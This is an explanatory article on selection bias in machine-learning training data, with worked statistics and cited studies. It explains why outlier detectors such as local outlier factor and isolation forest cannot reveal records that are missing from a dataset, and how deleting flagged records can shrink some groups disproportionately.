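# Selection bias in training data: why outlier detection misses it and how it can be detected

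## What selection bias is and what outlier detection looks for

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population that its users want to learn about. It arises when some members of that population were more likely than others to end up in the dataset, so it can occur even when every record is accurate. Outlier detection, a routine step in cleaning data for machine learning, instead looks for single records that differ sharply from the rest.

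Doctors can confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, only by an invasive examination of the arteries called catheterization, so only the patients they choose to examine get a definite diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which cases have one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) uses emergency-department data from an urban academic hospital. In these data, 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days, and in 49.7% of them the patient had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days. Another 65,854 visits led to neither catheterization nor a stress test, and in 12.7% of those the patient had such an event. Someone who had only the 2,437 catheterization records could check each one against the hospital's files, find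 no mistake, and still conclude that half of such emergency patients are about to have a serious cardiac event.

Models trained on those records also perform poorly on untested patients. The researchers trained three models to predict, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which catheterized patients would go on to have a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 when predicting cardiac events among untested patients, which is worse than chance. The outcomes differ because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent, and this could explain part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because models trained to recognize kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG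 scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and events.

### The selection formula

The target population is the set of people, events or documents on which a model will have to work. Each member has recorded features $x$ and an outcome $y$. The selection indicator $S$ is 1 if the member is in the dataset and 0 if not, and the selection probability $P(S=1 \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a member with those features and that outcome is included. In an example from *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026), the target population is the whole United States, $S$ indicates whether a person attended one particular hospital, and income, education and disability status influence who attends.

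Bayes' rule then gives the distribution that the dataset follows:

$$p(x, y \mid S=1) = \frac{p(x, y)\, P(S=1 \mid x, y)}{P(S=1)}$$

The denominator is a constant, the overall share of the population that was selected, so the observed distribution is proportional to the true distribution multiplied by the selection probability.

The hospital counts illustrate the formula. The catheterized and untested visits total 68,291, of which 14.0% had a cardiac event. Doctors catheterized 12.6% of the patients who had an event and 2.1% of those who did not, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Multiplying the pooled odds of an event, 0.163, by that ratio gives odds of 0.99, or a probability of 49.7%, which is exactly the rate in the catheterization records. Doctors chose patients by their symptoms, blood tests and history, not by what happened a month later. These tend to accompany cardiac events, which is enough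 to make $S$ depend on $y$.

Someone with only the dataset can observe the left-hand side of the formula but can't separate the two factors in the numerator without outside information or an assumption.

### Three kinds of dependence

The effect of selection on a model depends on which variables influence the probability of selection. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) set out the possible cases for machine learning, borrowing from the statistics of missing data.

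**Selection unrelated to the data.** If everyone has the same probability of being selected, that probability cancels out of the formula and the dataset is an ordinary random sample. The only disadvantage for a model trained on it is having fewer examples to learn from. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".

In **selection on recorded features**, inclusion in the dataset depends on the features $x$ but, among people with the same $x$, not on the outcome $y$. For example, a clinic's data might over-represent young people but record everyone's age. The dataset then has the wrong mix of features, but the relation between features and outcome is unchanged: $p(y \mid x, S=1) = p(y \mid x)$. Statisticians call this missing at random, and *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) treats it as equivalent to covariate shift in machine learning.

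This harms some learning methods but not others. Zadrozny took the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, and drew training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as people over 30, then tested on data without that skew. For logistic regression, which models $p(y \mid x)$ directly, the gap in error between skewed and unskewed training data shrank as the samples grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, the error rose as the skewed sample grew. A decision-tree learner that Zadrozny had expected to do poorly did very well. The good result for logistic regression requires that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being included and that the fitted curve has roughly the right shape. A curve with the wrong shape will fit best where the data happen to be dense.

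Even when the model has learned the right relation, measuring its error is a separate problem, because developers usually hold back part of the dataset as a test set, which has the same skew. Ulichney and Coston (2026) explain in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that a model that does badly on people who are rare in the dataset but common in the target population will look better on the test set than it turns out to be in use. They also note that developers cannot use the data to directly test the underlying assumption that selection is unrelated to the outcome once the recorded features are known.

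**Selection on the outcome or on unrecorded features.** Here the relation between $x$ and $y$ itself changes. For an outcome with two values, the formula above becomes

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, S=1)}{P(y=0 \mid x, S=1)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid x, y=1)}{P(S=1 \mid x, y=0)}$$

so a model learns the true odds multiplied by a ratio of selection probabilities. A theorem in *How to be fair?* (2024) covers the simpler situation in which that ratio is constant within each group of people. The model's risk estimates for a group are then too high or too low, but it still ranks the group's members correctly, and anyone who knew the ratio could undo the damage. When the ratio varies with $x$, even the ranking can fail. Statisticians call these data not missing at random.

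A simulation by Schubert and colleagues shows how far this can go. In one version, 70% of disease cases leave no trace on the ECG. Patients with such hidden disease usually show some other warning sign (90% of them do, against 10% of everyone else), and doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. Without the sign, the chance of a test runs from 5% for the most normal ECG to 90% for the most abnormal. Working through those settings gives the following risks of disease:

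| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

An abnormal ECG indicates higher risk in the population but lower risk among tested patients, because hardly anyone with a normal ECG gets tested unless they have another warning sign. A model that estimated risk perfectly for tested patients would therefore rank untested patients backwards, and in the simulation its AUROC among them was 0.38. Reweighting the tested patients by the true selection probabilities, which take the other warning sign into account, prevented this reversal, but reweighting by their ECGs alone did not. This fits Zadrozny's remark that learning in this situation is hopeless without data on the variables that drove selection, both for the people included and for those left out.

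Testing in this example is a collider, a variable that two others both cause. Selecting on a collider creates a correlation between its causes that doesn't exist in the population. *Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) gives a minimal example in which two independent numbers between 0 and 1 are drawn and the pair is kept only if the sum exceeds 1. In the remaining pairs, the two numbers have a correlation of −0.5.

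### Imbalance, wrong labels and sampling error

A dataset is imbalanced when its groups or classes have unequal numbers of records, but it may still represent the population accurately. MIT's *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*, a set of lecture notes, uses the example of card fraud at 0.2% of transactions. A dataset with 0.2% fraud is badly imbalanced but unbiased in its fraud rate. A balanced dataset can also be unrepresentative, as when a spam filter is trained on half spam and half ordinary mail but 90% of real mail is spam.

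A wrong label is an error in an existing record, whereas selection bias can leave the record out entirely. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are sick. If a clerk marks 20 of the sick patients as healthy, the file shows 30 sick out of 100, and rechecking those 20 records could expose the error. If the same 20 patients never come to the clinic, the file shows 30 sick out of 80. Every entry is correct, and the missing patients have no records to recheck.

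Random sampling error comes from chance, and larger samples reduce it. They don't reduce selection bias, as *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) points out, because a growing dataset converges on the distribution of the selected cases ($S=1$). In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, enough for a textbook margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. By the end of May, the survey put uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The underlying study, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), calculated that the survey was about as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Some of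 the 17-point error may come from people misreporting their vaccinations, which is measurement error rather than selection bias.

### How outlier detectors compute a score

An outlier is a record that differs markedly from the others in the same dataset. The MIT notes list several causes, including faulty sensors, missing fields, malicious inputs and real but rare events. A detector gives each record an outlier score and flags those with scores beyond a threshold. All the methods below compute the score by comparing a record with other records in the dataset.

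The oldest outlier detection rules apply to one number at a time. The three-standard-deviation rule flags any value more than $3\sigma$ from the mean $\mu$, where $\sigma$ is the dataset's standard deviation. The statistician John Tukey's interquartile-range rule uses the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, which bound the middle half of the values. It flags anything below $Q_1 - 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$ or above $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$.

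Local outlier factor (LOF) works with many features at once and asks whether a record sits in a sparser spot than its neighbors do. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, set out the calculation. For a record $p$, find the $k$ nearest records. Measure the distance from $p$ to each neighbor $o$, but never count it as less than the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbor, a floor that steadies the result in crowded regions. The local density of $p$, written $\mathrm{LRD}_k(p)$, is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The score is the neighbors' average density divided by that of $p$:

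$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{LRD}_k(o)}{\mathrm{LRD}_k(p)}$$

where $N_k(p)$ is the set of neighbors. A score near 1 is ordinary. A score of 3 means that the neighbors' surroundings are on average three times as dense.

Isolation forest measures how easy a record is to separate from the rest. It picks a random feature and a random cut-off, splits the data there, and repeats within each part until every record is isolated. Records far from the others tend to be isolated after a few splits. The method builds many of these random trees, averages the number of splits $h(p)$ that record $p$ needed, and computes $2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(p)]/c(n)}$, where $c(n)$ is a typical number of splits for a tree built on $n$ records. With 256 records per tree, the setting that Ding and colleagues used, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A record that needs that many splits scores 0.5, and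 one that needs only four scores 0.76. The user normally also sets in advance what share of records to flag. The right share is generally unknown, so *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reported results for a range of settings.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a much shorter code and then approximately reconstructs the record from it. Training minimizes the total reconstruction error over the dataset, so the network learns to reconstruct common patterns well. A record's outlier score is its own reconstruction error, often measured as the squared distance between the original and the reconstructed version.

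### Masking

Masking is the failure to flag unusual records because they lie close together. *Outliagnostics* (2019) describes a masked outlier as one that shows up only after someone deletes another outlier. For example, if 90 readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single added reading of 10 lies 6.9 standard deviations from the new mean, and the three-standard-deviation rule flags it. If ten readings of 10 are added instead, the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.1. Each added reading then lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags none of them. The interquartile rule still flags all ten if the other readings follow a bell curve, because quartiles barely move when a tenth of the data is unusual. It fails once the unusual readings make up more than a quarter of the data.

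LOF's results depend heavily on $k$. Ding and colleagues prove that, for an idealized cluster of outliers with the same spacing as the normal records, LOF misses the whole cluster unless $k$ is larger than the number of records in it. With $k = 20$ and 30 fraudulent accounts that resemble one another, each account's nearest neighbors are all fraudulent, so the densities match and all 30 scores are near 1.

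Isolation forest resists masking better, because a single random split can separate a whole cluster from the rest of the data. It still has to separate the cluster's members from each other, which takes more splits when there are more of them. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) proves that, for a cluster at the edge of one-dimensional data, the gap needed to detect all of its members grows with the square of their number. Autoencoders also did fairly well on small clusters in experiments by Ding and colleagues, where the clustered outliers remained hard to compress. But a larger cluster contributes more to the total error, so training fits its pattern more closely and its members' outlier scores fall.

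## Why outlier detection misses systematic selection

Outlier detectors only compare a dataset's records with one another, so they cannot detect a difference between the dataset and the target population. In fact, without an assumption about the population or about how records came to be included, no calculation on the dataset alone can determine whether selection took place.

### Absent records get no score

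The formal definition of an outlier shows where the gap lies. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from a distribution of normal behavior with density $p^+(x)$. The anomalies are the points where that density is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

The definition would at least refer to the right distribution if $p^+$ were the density of the target population. But $p^+$ is known in only a few settings, such as those governed by certain laws of physics, so detectors have to estimate it. According to *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, they fit the regions where the data are most concentrated. In a selected dataset, those regions follow $p(x \mid S=1)$, which is the population density reweighted by the selection probability. The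 detector therefore compares each record against a standard that already includes the distortion.

An outlier detector's output is also limited to the records it is run on, because it consists of one score per record. A detector run on the 2,437 catheterization records from the emergency-department data returns 2,437 scores and no information about the 65,854 untested visits.

Much of robust statistics deals with contamination, in which an adversary replaces some records with arbitrary values. Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis (2026) contrast this with truncation, in which records from some unknown region never appear, in *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian*. Suppose that 1% of people have hospital bills of \$100,000 in a year and everyone else has none, so the average bill is \$1,000. If the 1% never enter the dataset, every record is zero, and so is the average. Outlier detection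 can't flag anything because the records are all identical, and collecting a million more in the same way would only add zeros.

Wang and colleagues calculate how large such errors can get. If a population has a finite standard deviation and nothing else is known about its shape, losing a share $\varepsilon$ of it can move the mean by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. For a loss of 1%, this limit is 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an actual shift of 0.1 in the hospital example. They also prove that when the true mean is closer to zero than roughly this limit, even unlimited data cannot distinguish it from zero.

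Most selection reduces the number of records in a region without removing them all. If the selection probability changes gradually with $x$, a record's neighbors had nearly the same chance of inclusion as the record itself. If half the people in a region fail to respond, the remaining records lie farther apart, but the local density falls by the same factor for each record and its neighbors. The change therefore cancels out of the local outlier factor, and scores stay near 1, as they do where everyone responded. Selection leaves isolated points only where it removes almost every record in an area. A detector may well flag those remaining records, but it cannot flag the people who are missing from the data.

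When the user fixes the share of records to flag, the number of flags doesn't indicate whether selection has occurred. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, set isolation forest to flag 1% of records. At that setting, it flags about ten of 1,000 records whether they are a fair random sample or what remains after half the population has dropped out, though selection may change which ten it flags.

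### Half the population lost and nothing flagged

In the example from Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, $X$ and $Y$ are independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and selection keeps only the cases with $X + Y > 1$. The two simplest detection rules can also be checked exactly on this example. On a plot, the population fills a square, and the selected cases fill its upper right triangle, which is half of the square.

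For a given value $x$ of $X$, the condition keeps $Y$ between $1-x$ and 1, a strip of length $x$. The kept values of $X$ therefore have density $2x$. Their mean is $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$ and their variance is $1/2 - 4/9 = 1/18$. The share of kept cases below $x$ is $x^2$, so the lower and upper quartiles are $\sqrt{0.25}$ and $\sqrt{0.75}$. The mean of the product $XY$ is $5/12$, so the covariance is $5/12 - 4/9 = -1/36$ and the correlation is $-0.5$. By symmetry, $Y$ has the same mean, variance and quartiles as $X$.

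| | Whole population | Kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $X$ | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Standard deviation of $X$ | 0.289 | 0.236 |
| Quartiles of $X$ | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.500 and 0.866 |
| Correlation of $X$ and $Y$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Range allowed by the three-standard-deviation rule | −0.366 to 1.366 | −0.040 to 1.374 |
| Range allowed by the interquartile rule | −0.500 to 1.500 | −0.049 to 1.415 |
| Values flagged | none | none |

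Every value lies between 0 and 1, so neither rule flags anything before or after selection. Considering the two variables together doesn't help. The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the center while allowing for correlation, and the most extreme kept cases, at the corners of the triangle, are 2.83 away. Local outlier factor also has little to detect, because the kept cases are spread as evenly as before. Those along the cut have empty space on one side, but so do cases along the edges of the intact square.

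Kaltenpoth and Vreeken also give a version with a little random noise added to the sum before the cut. Kept and dropped cases then overlap around the diagonal, and the effect of selection becomes harder to notice.

A plot of the kept cases shows that half the square is empty, and their correlation is −0.5, but neither observation proves that selection took place. If, for some physical reason, $X$ and $Y$ couldn't both be small, a fair random sample could fill the same triangle. Only someone who already knows that $X$ and $Y$ are independent and uniform can conclude that half the cases are missing.

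### One file, several populations

Suppose a health survey has 1,000 records, 800 from city residents (group A) and 200 from rural residents (group B). Assume for now that within each group everyone had the same chance of being included. Here are three ways in which a region of 10,000 people could have produced the file:

| City residents | Rural residents | Chance of inclusion, city | Chance of inclusion, rural | Expected records |
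|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 800 and 200 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 16% | 4% | 800 and 200 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 40% | 2.5% | 800 and 200 |

The first row describes an 80/20 population sampled evenly, with no selection bias. In the second, the population is 50/50 and rural residents were a quarter as likely to be included. All three rows can produce exactly the same file. A detector's output depends only on the file, so it would be the same in all three cases. (Isolation forest uses random splits, so its output varies from run to run, but it varies in the same way in each case.) The detector therefore can't distinguish the first case, where the sample is unbiased, from the other two, where it is biased.

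Statisticians say that the population's composition is not identifiable, meaning that the observed data and the stated assumptions together don't determine it. Some of the three rows may still be more plausible than others. Someone with good reason to think the first row three times as likely as the second can still think so after reading the file, because the file is equally probable under both.

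Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Let $q(x, y)$ be the distribution of the dataset and let $p'(x, y)$ be any candidate population for which the ratio $q/p'$ has a finite maximum. Now suppose that people entered the dataset with probability

$$P'(S=1 \mid x, y) = c\,\frac{q(x, y)}{p'(x, y)}$$

where the constant $c$ is small enough to keep this at or below 1. Multiplying the candidate population by this selection probability gives $c\,q(x, y)$, which is the distribution of the dataset up to a constant. Every such candidate therefore comes with a selection rule that reproduces the data exactly. One of the candidates is $q$ itself, for which the selection probability is the same for everyone, so "no selection bias" always fits as well.

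### Selection on outcomes within a group

Suppose a census shows that half the region's people are rural. Only the second row of the table fits, but the same problem arises within the rural group. Suppose 50 of its 200 records show diabetes. The rural population of 5,000 might include 1,250 people with diabetes, a rate of 25%, if everyone had a 4% chance of inclusion. Or it might include 2,000 people with diabetes, a rate of 40%, if they had a 2.5% chance of inclusion and everyone else had a 5% chance. Both versions produce 50 records with diabetes and 150 without, and both are consistent with the census.

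Splitting the rural group by age or income leaves the same ambiguity within each smaller group, because people with diabetes might be harder to reach at every age and income. In general, when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, the observed data cannot identify the quantities of interest without further assumptions (*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, 2022).

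Knowing that a population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is not always enough to tell which way selection has biased the data. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (Miao, Ding and Geng, 2015) gives two such populations. One has a mean of 1, and its higher values are more likely to be recorded, with probability $1/(1+e^{1.5-y})$. The other has a mean of 2, and its lower values are more likely to be recorded, with probability $1/(1+e^{y-1.5})$. The two recorded distributions are identical, with a symmetrical hump centered on 1.5. Both rules also record the same share of their populations, about 40%, so even knowing exactly how many people are missing would not reveal whether the recorded average is too high or too low. The three-standard-deviation rule flags about 0.3% of the recorded values, the same share it flags in a bell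 curve with no missing data.

Keeping a partial record of everybody doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives an example equivalent to three medical tests, each equally likely to come out positive or negative and independent of the others. A third of patients take all three, a third skip the last one, and a third skip the last two. If patients skip tests purely by chance, half of those who skip only the last test would have tested positive on it. Under another rule in the paper, skipping depends on that unseen result, and three quarters of the same group would have tested positive. The recorded data have exactly the same distribution under both rules, and so does any statistic computed from them, whatever the sample size.

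### Would a better detector succeed?

Newer detectors perform better but share these limits. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced OutFormer, a neural network that was trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets to spot outliers and can score a new dataset without further training. On ADBench, a standard collection of test datasets, OutFormer had the best average rank of 12 methods, at 4.0, compared with 6.0 for local outlier factor and 8.5 for isolation forest. But it still labels only the records that a user supplies, taking other records as its examples of what is normal.

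Even a detector that never made a mistake would flag none of the 1,000 records in the health survey, because all of them are genuine and none is strange. That result would be correct in each of the three versions of the region. Better outlier detection can't supply the missing information about the population.

*Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues, 2022) compares a dataset to a reflection in a mirror. A person who knows neither the mirror nor the scene in front of it cannot tell whether the reflection is distorted.

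Knowledge from outside the file can still reveal selection bias. An analyst who says that 20% rural looks low for this region is using such knowledge, and a program could do the same if its training data had included real population figures. It would then be comparing the file with figures learned in training rather than looking for outliers. OutFormer's training data were synthetic and contained no facts about any particular region.

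An outlier detector also gives the same output whether someone left people out deliberately or by accident. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how someone could do this deliberately, using an algorithm that selects genuine records to make an unfair decision-maker look fair.

### Assumptions that change the result

The simplest information to add is the population's true composition. If a census shows that the region is half urban and half rural, the 800 city records and 200 rural records imply that rural residents were $200/800$, or a quarter, as likely to be included as city residents. This calculation needs no outlier detection, but it doesn't answer the diabetes question. For that, an analyst needs either the true rural rate of diabetes or how likely people with diabetes were to be included relative to people without it. Either one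 can be calculated from the other with the selection formula.

Knowing the population's whole distribution makes many more kinds of selection detectable. In the triangle example, someone who knows that $X$ should be uniform between 0 and 1 expects 100 records to average 0.5, with a standard error of 0.029. The kept cases average 0.667, nearly six standard errors too high. *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* (De, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for populations with many independent features that all follow the same known distribution. Its algorithm detects a cut if a polynomial in the features can describe it. With $n$ features and a polynomial of degree $d$, the number of records needed grows in proportion to $n^{d/2}$. The triangle's cut has degree 1. The paper also notes that no method can detect a cut that may be arbitrarily complex, even when the population's distribution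 is known. A rule that drops half of all cases in a fine and scattered enough pattern leaves a sample that looks like the whole population.

Sometimes selection can be detected by knowing only the general shape of the population's distribution, not the exact distribution. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken prove that if the population belongs to a known exponential family, such as the bell curves, and selection is a clean straight-line cut on the recorded variables, then the dataset determines both the population and the cut. This theorem is one basis for their methods of detecting selection from a single dataset. It doesn't cover their triangle example, because uniform distributions over different regions do not form an exponential family.

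The bell-curve pair from Miao and colleagues shows that such results can depend on the exact shape of the selection curve. In that example, the chance of being recorded follows a logistic curve, a common S-shaped function. The data still determine the population's variance and how strongly the chance of being recorded depends on the outcome, but they may not determine the direction of that dependence. An analyst who knows the direction, for instance that richer people are less likely to answer an income survey, can recover everything. If the chance of being recorded instead follows a probit curve, an S-shaped curve built from the normal distribution, the data determine everything without that knowledge.

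Probit and logistic curves are nearly identical, differing mainly in the far tails, where a dataset has very few records. An estimate that relies on one of them being the right choice therefore gets most of its certainty from that assumption and little from the data. Consistent with this, Morikawa and colleagues conclude that for partially recorded data, assuming a bell-curve population does not by itself rule out selection that depends on the missing values.

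Answering causal questions requires the same kind of assumptions. Volunteers for biobanks, which store health data and samples for research, tend to be healthier and better off than the population they are meant to represent, so the average effect of a treatment among them can differ greatly from its effect in the population. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the population effect from data on such volunteers. These conditions are weaker than earlier ones but still restrict the probabilities of treatment and selection.

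Other assumptions limit the possible error without revealing whether selection occurred. Wang and colleagues consider populations that have plenty of cases close to the median in every direction. Losing a share $\varepsilon$ of such a population can shift its estimated center only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, not $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Cutting the missing share from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes the worst-case shift 100 times smaller instead of 10 times. But the analyst has to know $\varepsilon$ or an upper limit on it, and cannot get either from the dataset.

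## What outlier detection does find, and whom its deletions remove

Selection can still affect outlier scores because it changes how the remaining records are spread out. A group that has lost most of its members is small and sparse, and some detectors flag many of the records in such groups. Deleting the flagged records removes members who were still in the dataset and makes the group even smaller.

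### Patterns that raise outlier scores

Isolation forest and autoencoders compare a record with the whole dataset, so they can give high outlier scores to everyone in a sparse group, even people who are typical of it. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares a record only with its neighbors, so sparseness shared by the whole group affects the score much less.

Records in isolated clusters also get high LOF scores, unless the cluster has more than $k$ records and they mask one another. In one simulation by Ding and colleagues, some members of a group took on characteristics of another group, which split their own group into many small clusters. As more members did so, LOF flagged more of the split group, until it flagged nobody in the other group.

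Extreme values raise outlier scores most directly, and noisy measurement produces more of them. When Ding and colleagues increased the variance of one group's features, all four detectors they tested wrongly flagged more of that group's normal records, at least when the true outliers were scattered rather than clustered. Natural variation can have the same effect. The paper's example is a 2011 dispute in which Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block accounts with uncommon names because they presumed the accounts were fake. This risked excluding real people, particularly those with African first names.

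### Removing up to 80% of one group

Ding and colleagues used simulated data so they would know what was missing. They began with two groups of 1,000 records each, and every record had 15 features. Five features differed between the groups, five distinguished outliers from normal records, and five were irrelevant. Outliers made up 5% or 10% of each group. In some datasets the outliers formed a cluster, and in others they were scattered.

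The researchers then deleted records at random from one group, at rates from 1% to 80%, and ran four detectors on the remaining data: LOF, isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD. FairOD is an autoencoder that Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu introduced in *FAIROD* (2021) to equalize groups' flag rates. A group's flag rate is the share of its records that a detector marks as outliers. Each detector flagged as many records as there were true outliers. The researchers also used the true outliers to choose the best settings for LOF and the autoencoder, which an analyst with real data could seldom do.

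| Detector | Flag rate of the shrunken group | Group with more false alarms | Overall detection performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | Fell | Full-sized group | Fell |
| Isolation forest | Rose sharply | Shrunken group | Fell most |
| Autoencoder | Rose less sharply | Shrunken group | Fairly stable |
| FairOD | Stayed close to the other group's | Neither | Fairly stable |

Isolation forest found most of the shrunken group's true outliers, but it also flagged many normal members because it gives higher outlier scores to records that take fewer random splits to isolate. With 1,000 records in one group and 200 in the other, a tree of 256 records contains on average about 213 from the full group and 43 from the shrunken one. The groups lie far apart on five features, so a random split eventually separates them. After that, a typical record needs about 9.9 more splits to be isolated among 213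 records, but only about 6.7 among 43. Members of the shrunken group therefore score higher even when they are not unusual for their group.

LOF went the other way because deletions spread out the normal records, which masked the outliers. As a simplified example, suppose an outlier's nearest neighbors are all normal records 10 units away. If those records lie 2 units from their own neighbors, the outlier's LOF score is $10/2 = 5$. If deletions have spread them out to 5 units apart, the score falls to $10/5 = 2$, and at 10 units apart it is 1, the score of an ordinary record. Ding and colleagues prove a version of this result for clustered outliers. The masking did not come from a value of $k$ too small for the cluster of outliers, since with 80% of the group gone, the best setting was $k = 154$ and only 24 of the group's outliers remained. Because the total number of flags was fixed, outliers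 that LOF missed in the shrunken group left more flags for normal records in the full one.

A group of 200 contributes much less to the autoencoder's total error than a group of 1,000, so the network learns the smaller group's patterns less well and reconstructs its members poorly.

### Removing only one group's positive cases

In another condition, the researchers deleted only outliers from one group. The outliers represented positive cases, such as people who commit fraud. At the highest deletion rate, a group with 100 outliers and 900 normal records kept 20 outliers and all 900 normal records. Its apparent rate of positive cases dropped from 10% to 2.2%, while the other group's stayed at 10%.

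Overall detection performance barely changed, because the deletion removed only 80 of 2,000 records and left most of the data looking much as before. But the deletion selected records by outcome, which can damage a model far more than losing a random share of a group. A model trained on the remaining records would learn that one group is much less risky than the other, although the two were originally equally risky.

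Flag rates changed somewhat. With clustered outliers, the other group still had its full cluster of 100. These outliers partly masked one another from LOF, so some of LOF's flags moved to the group with missing cases. All four detectors flagged that group at a higher rate than its remaining outliers justified, so more of its flags were false alarms.

These experiments measured which records the detectors flagged, not whether the detectors could reveal that people were missing from the data. Flag rates are not a reliable sign of missing people, because the same random deletion raised one detector's flag rate for the shrunken group and lowered another's. They also don't distinguish selection from real differences between groups. When Ding and colleagues simulated groups with different outlier rates, the results resembled those from deleting one group's outliers. The 2024 study used simple simulated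 data with one kind of bias at a time, so it shows how these four detectors can behave but not how large the effects are in practice.

### Deletion as another selection step

A record in a cleaned dataset has passed through two selections, one when someone collected it and another when the cleaning step kept it:

$$P(\text{in cleaned data} \mid x, y) = P(S=1 \mid x, y) \times P(\text{kept} \mid x, y, S=1)$$

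The health survey has 800 city records and 200 rural records. If a detector flags 3% of the city records and 15% of the rural ones, deleting the flagged records leaves 776 city and 170 rural records, and the rural share falls from 20% to 18%. If half the region's residents are rural, a rural resident was 25% as likely as a city resident to be in the data before the deletions and 22% as likely afterward.

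Deletion can also introduce bias into a sample that had none. In the earlier example, 1% of people have hospital bills of \$100,000 and the rest have none. In a fair sample of 10,000, the 100 large bills lie almost ten standard deviations above the mean, so the three-standard-deviation rule flags them all. The interquartile rule also flags them, because both quartiles are zero. Deleting these records removes everyone who was ill and lowers the average bill from \$1,000 to zero.

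The damage depends on which columns the detector uses. A rule that uses only features works like selection on recorded features, though it leaves a model with few or no examples of unusual people. A rule that uses the outcome, as with the hospital bills, also changes the relation between features and outcome.

Some studies have measured how deletion affects different groups in real data. *Picket* (2020), which introduced a detector for corrupted records in tables, compared the share of clean records that majority and minority groups kept after filtering. The difference was below 5 percentage points for most attributes with its own detector, but some other detectors favored the majority for certain attributes. *Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers* (2025) tested clustering algorithms that can discard some records as outliers, and scored their unfairness on a measure where 1 is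 ideal. Two algorithms that ignored group membership scored 1.12 and 1.25 on the Adult dataset and 1.5 and 2 on a banking dataset. Both scored 13 on synthetic data with a known group structure. A version with a fairness constraint stayed close to 1, with no significant increase in clustering cost.

MIT's lecture notes warn against discarding outliers blindly and suggest that an expert review them. But reviewers can make the same mistake as software. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, asked 51 people to look for errors in small tables modeled on Canadian census data. The participants often flagged valid but unusual combinations as errors. The tables included entries for a woman who managed construction projects in Yukon and a software engineer in the remote territory of Nunavut who earned \$112,000. Participants also flagged correct entries that were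 only formatted differently, and technically experienced people made these mistakes too.

Deletion doesn't always hurt the group that a model serves worst. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) used a method that emphasizes training examples an initial model gets wrong. Removing outliers from those examples improved accuracy for the worst-served group on MultiNLI, a language benchmark. The paper suggests that part of the gain may have come from removing wrongly labeled examples. Results are also mixed for data pruning, which discards training examples to make training more efficient. *DRoP* (2024) found that leading pruning methods widened the accuracy gaps between classes, but it also cites earlier work in which discarding only 10–20% of the data helped the weakest classes.

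### Cleaning five real datasets

Guha and colleagues studied five widely used datasets on income, credit and heart disease. They first tested whether suspected errors were more common among groups that have historically faced discrimination, defined by sex, race or age. In four of six comparisons, the disadvantaged group had more records with missing values. Outliers showed no consistent pattern, and the results depended heavily on the rule used to detect them. Suspected label errors were in most cases more common in the privileged group. They concluded that, apart from missing values, data errors were not generally related to group membership.

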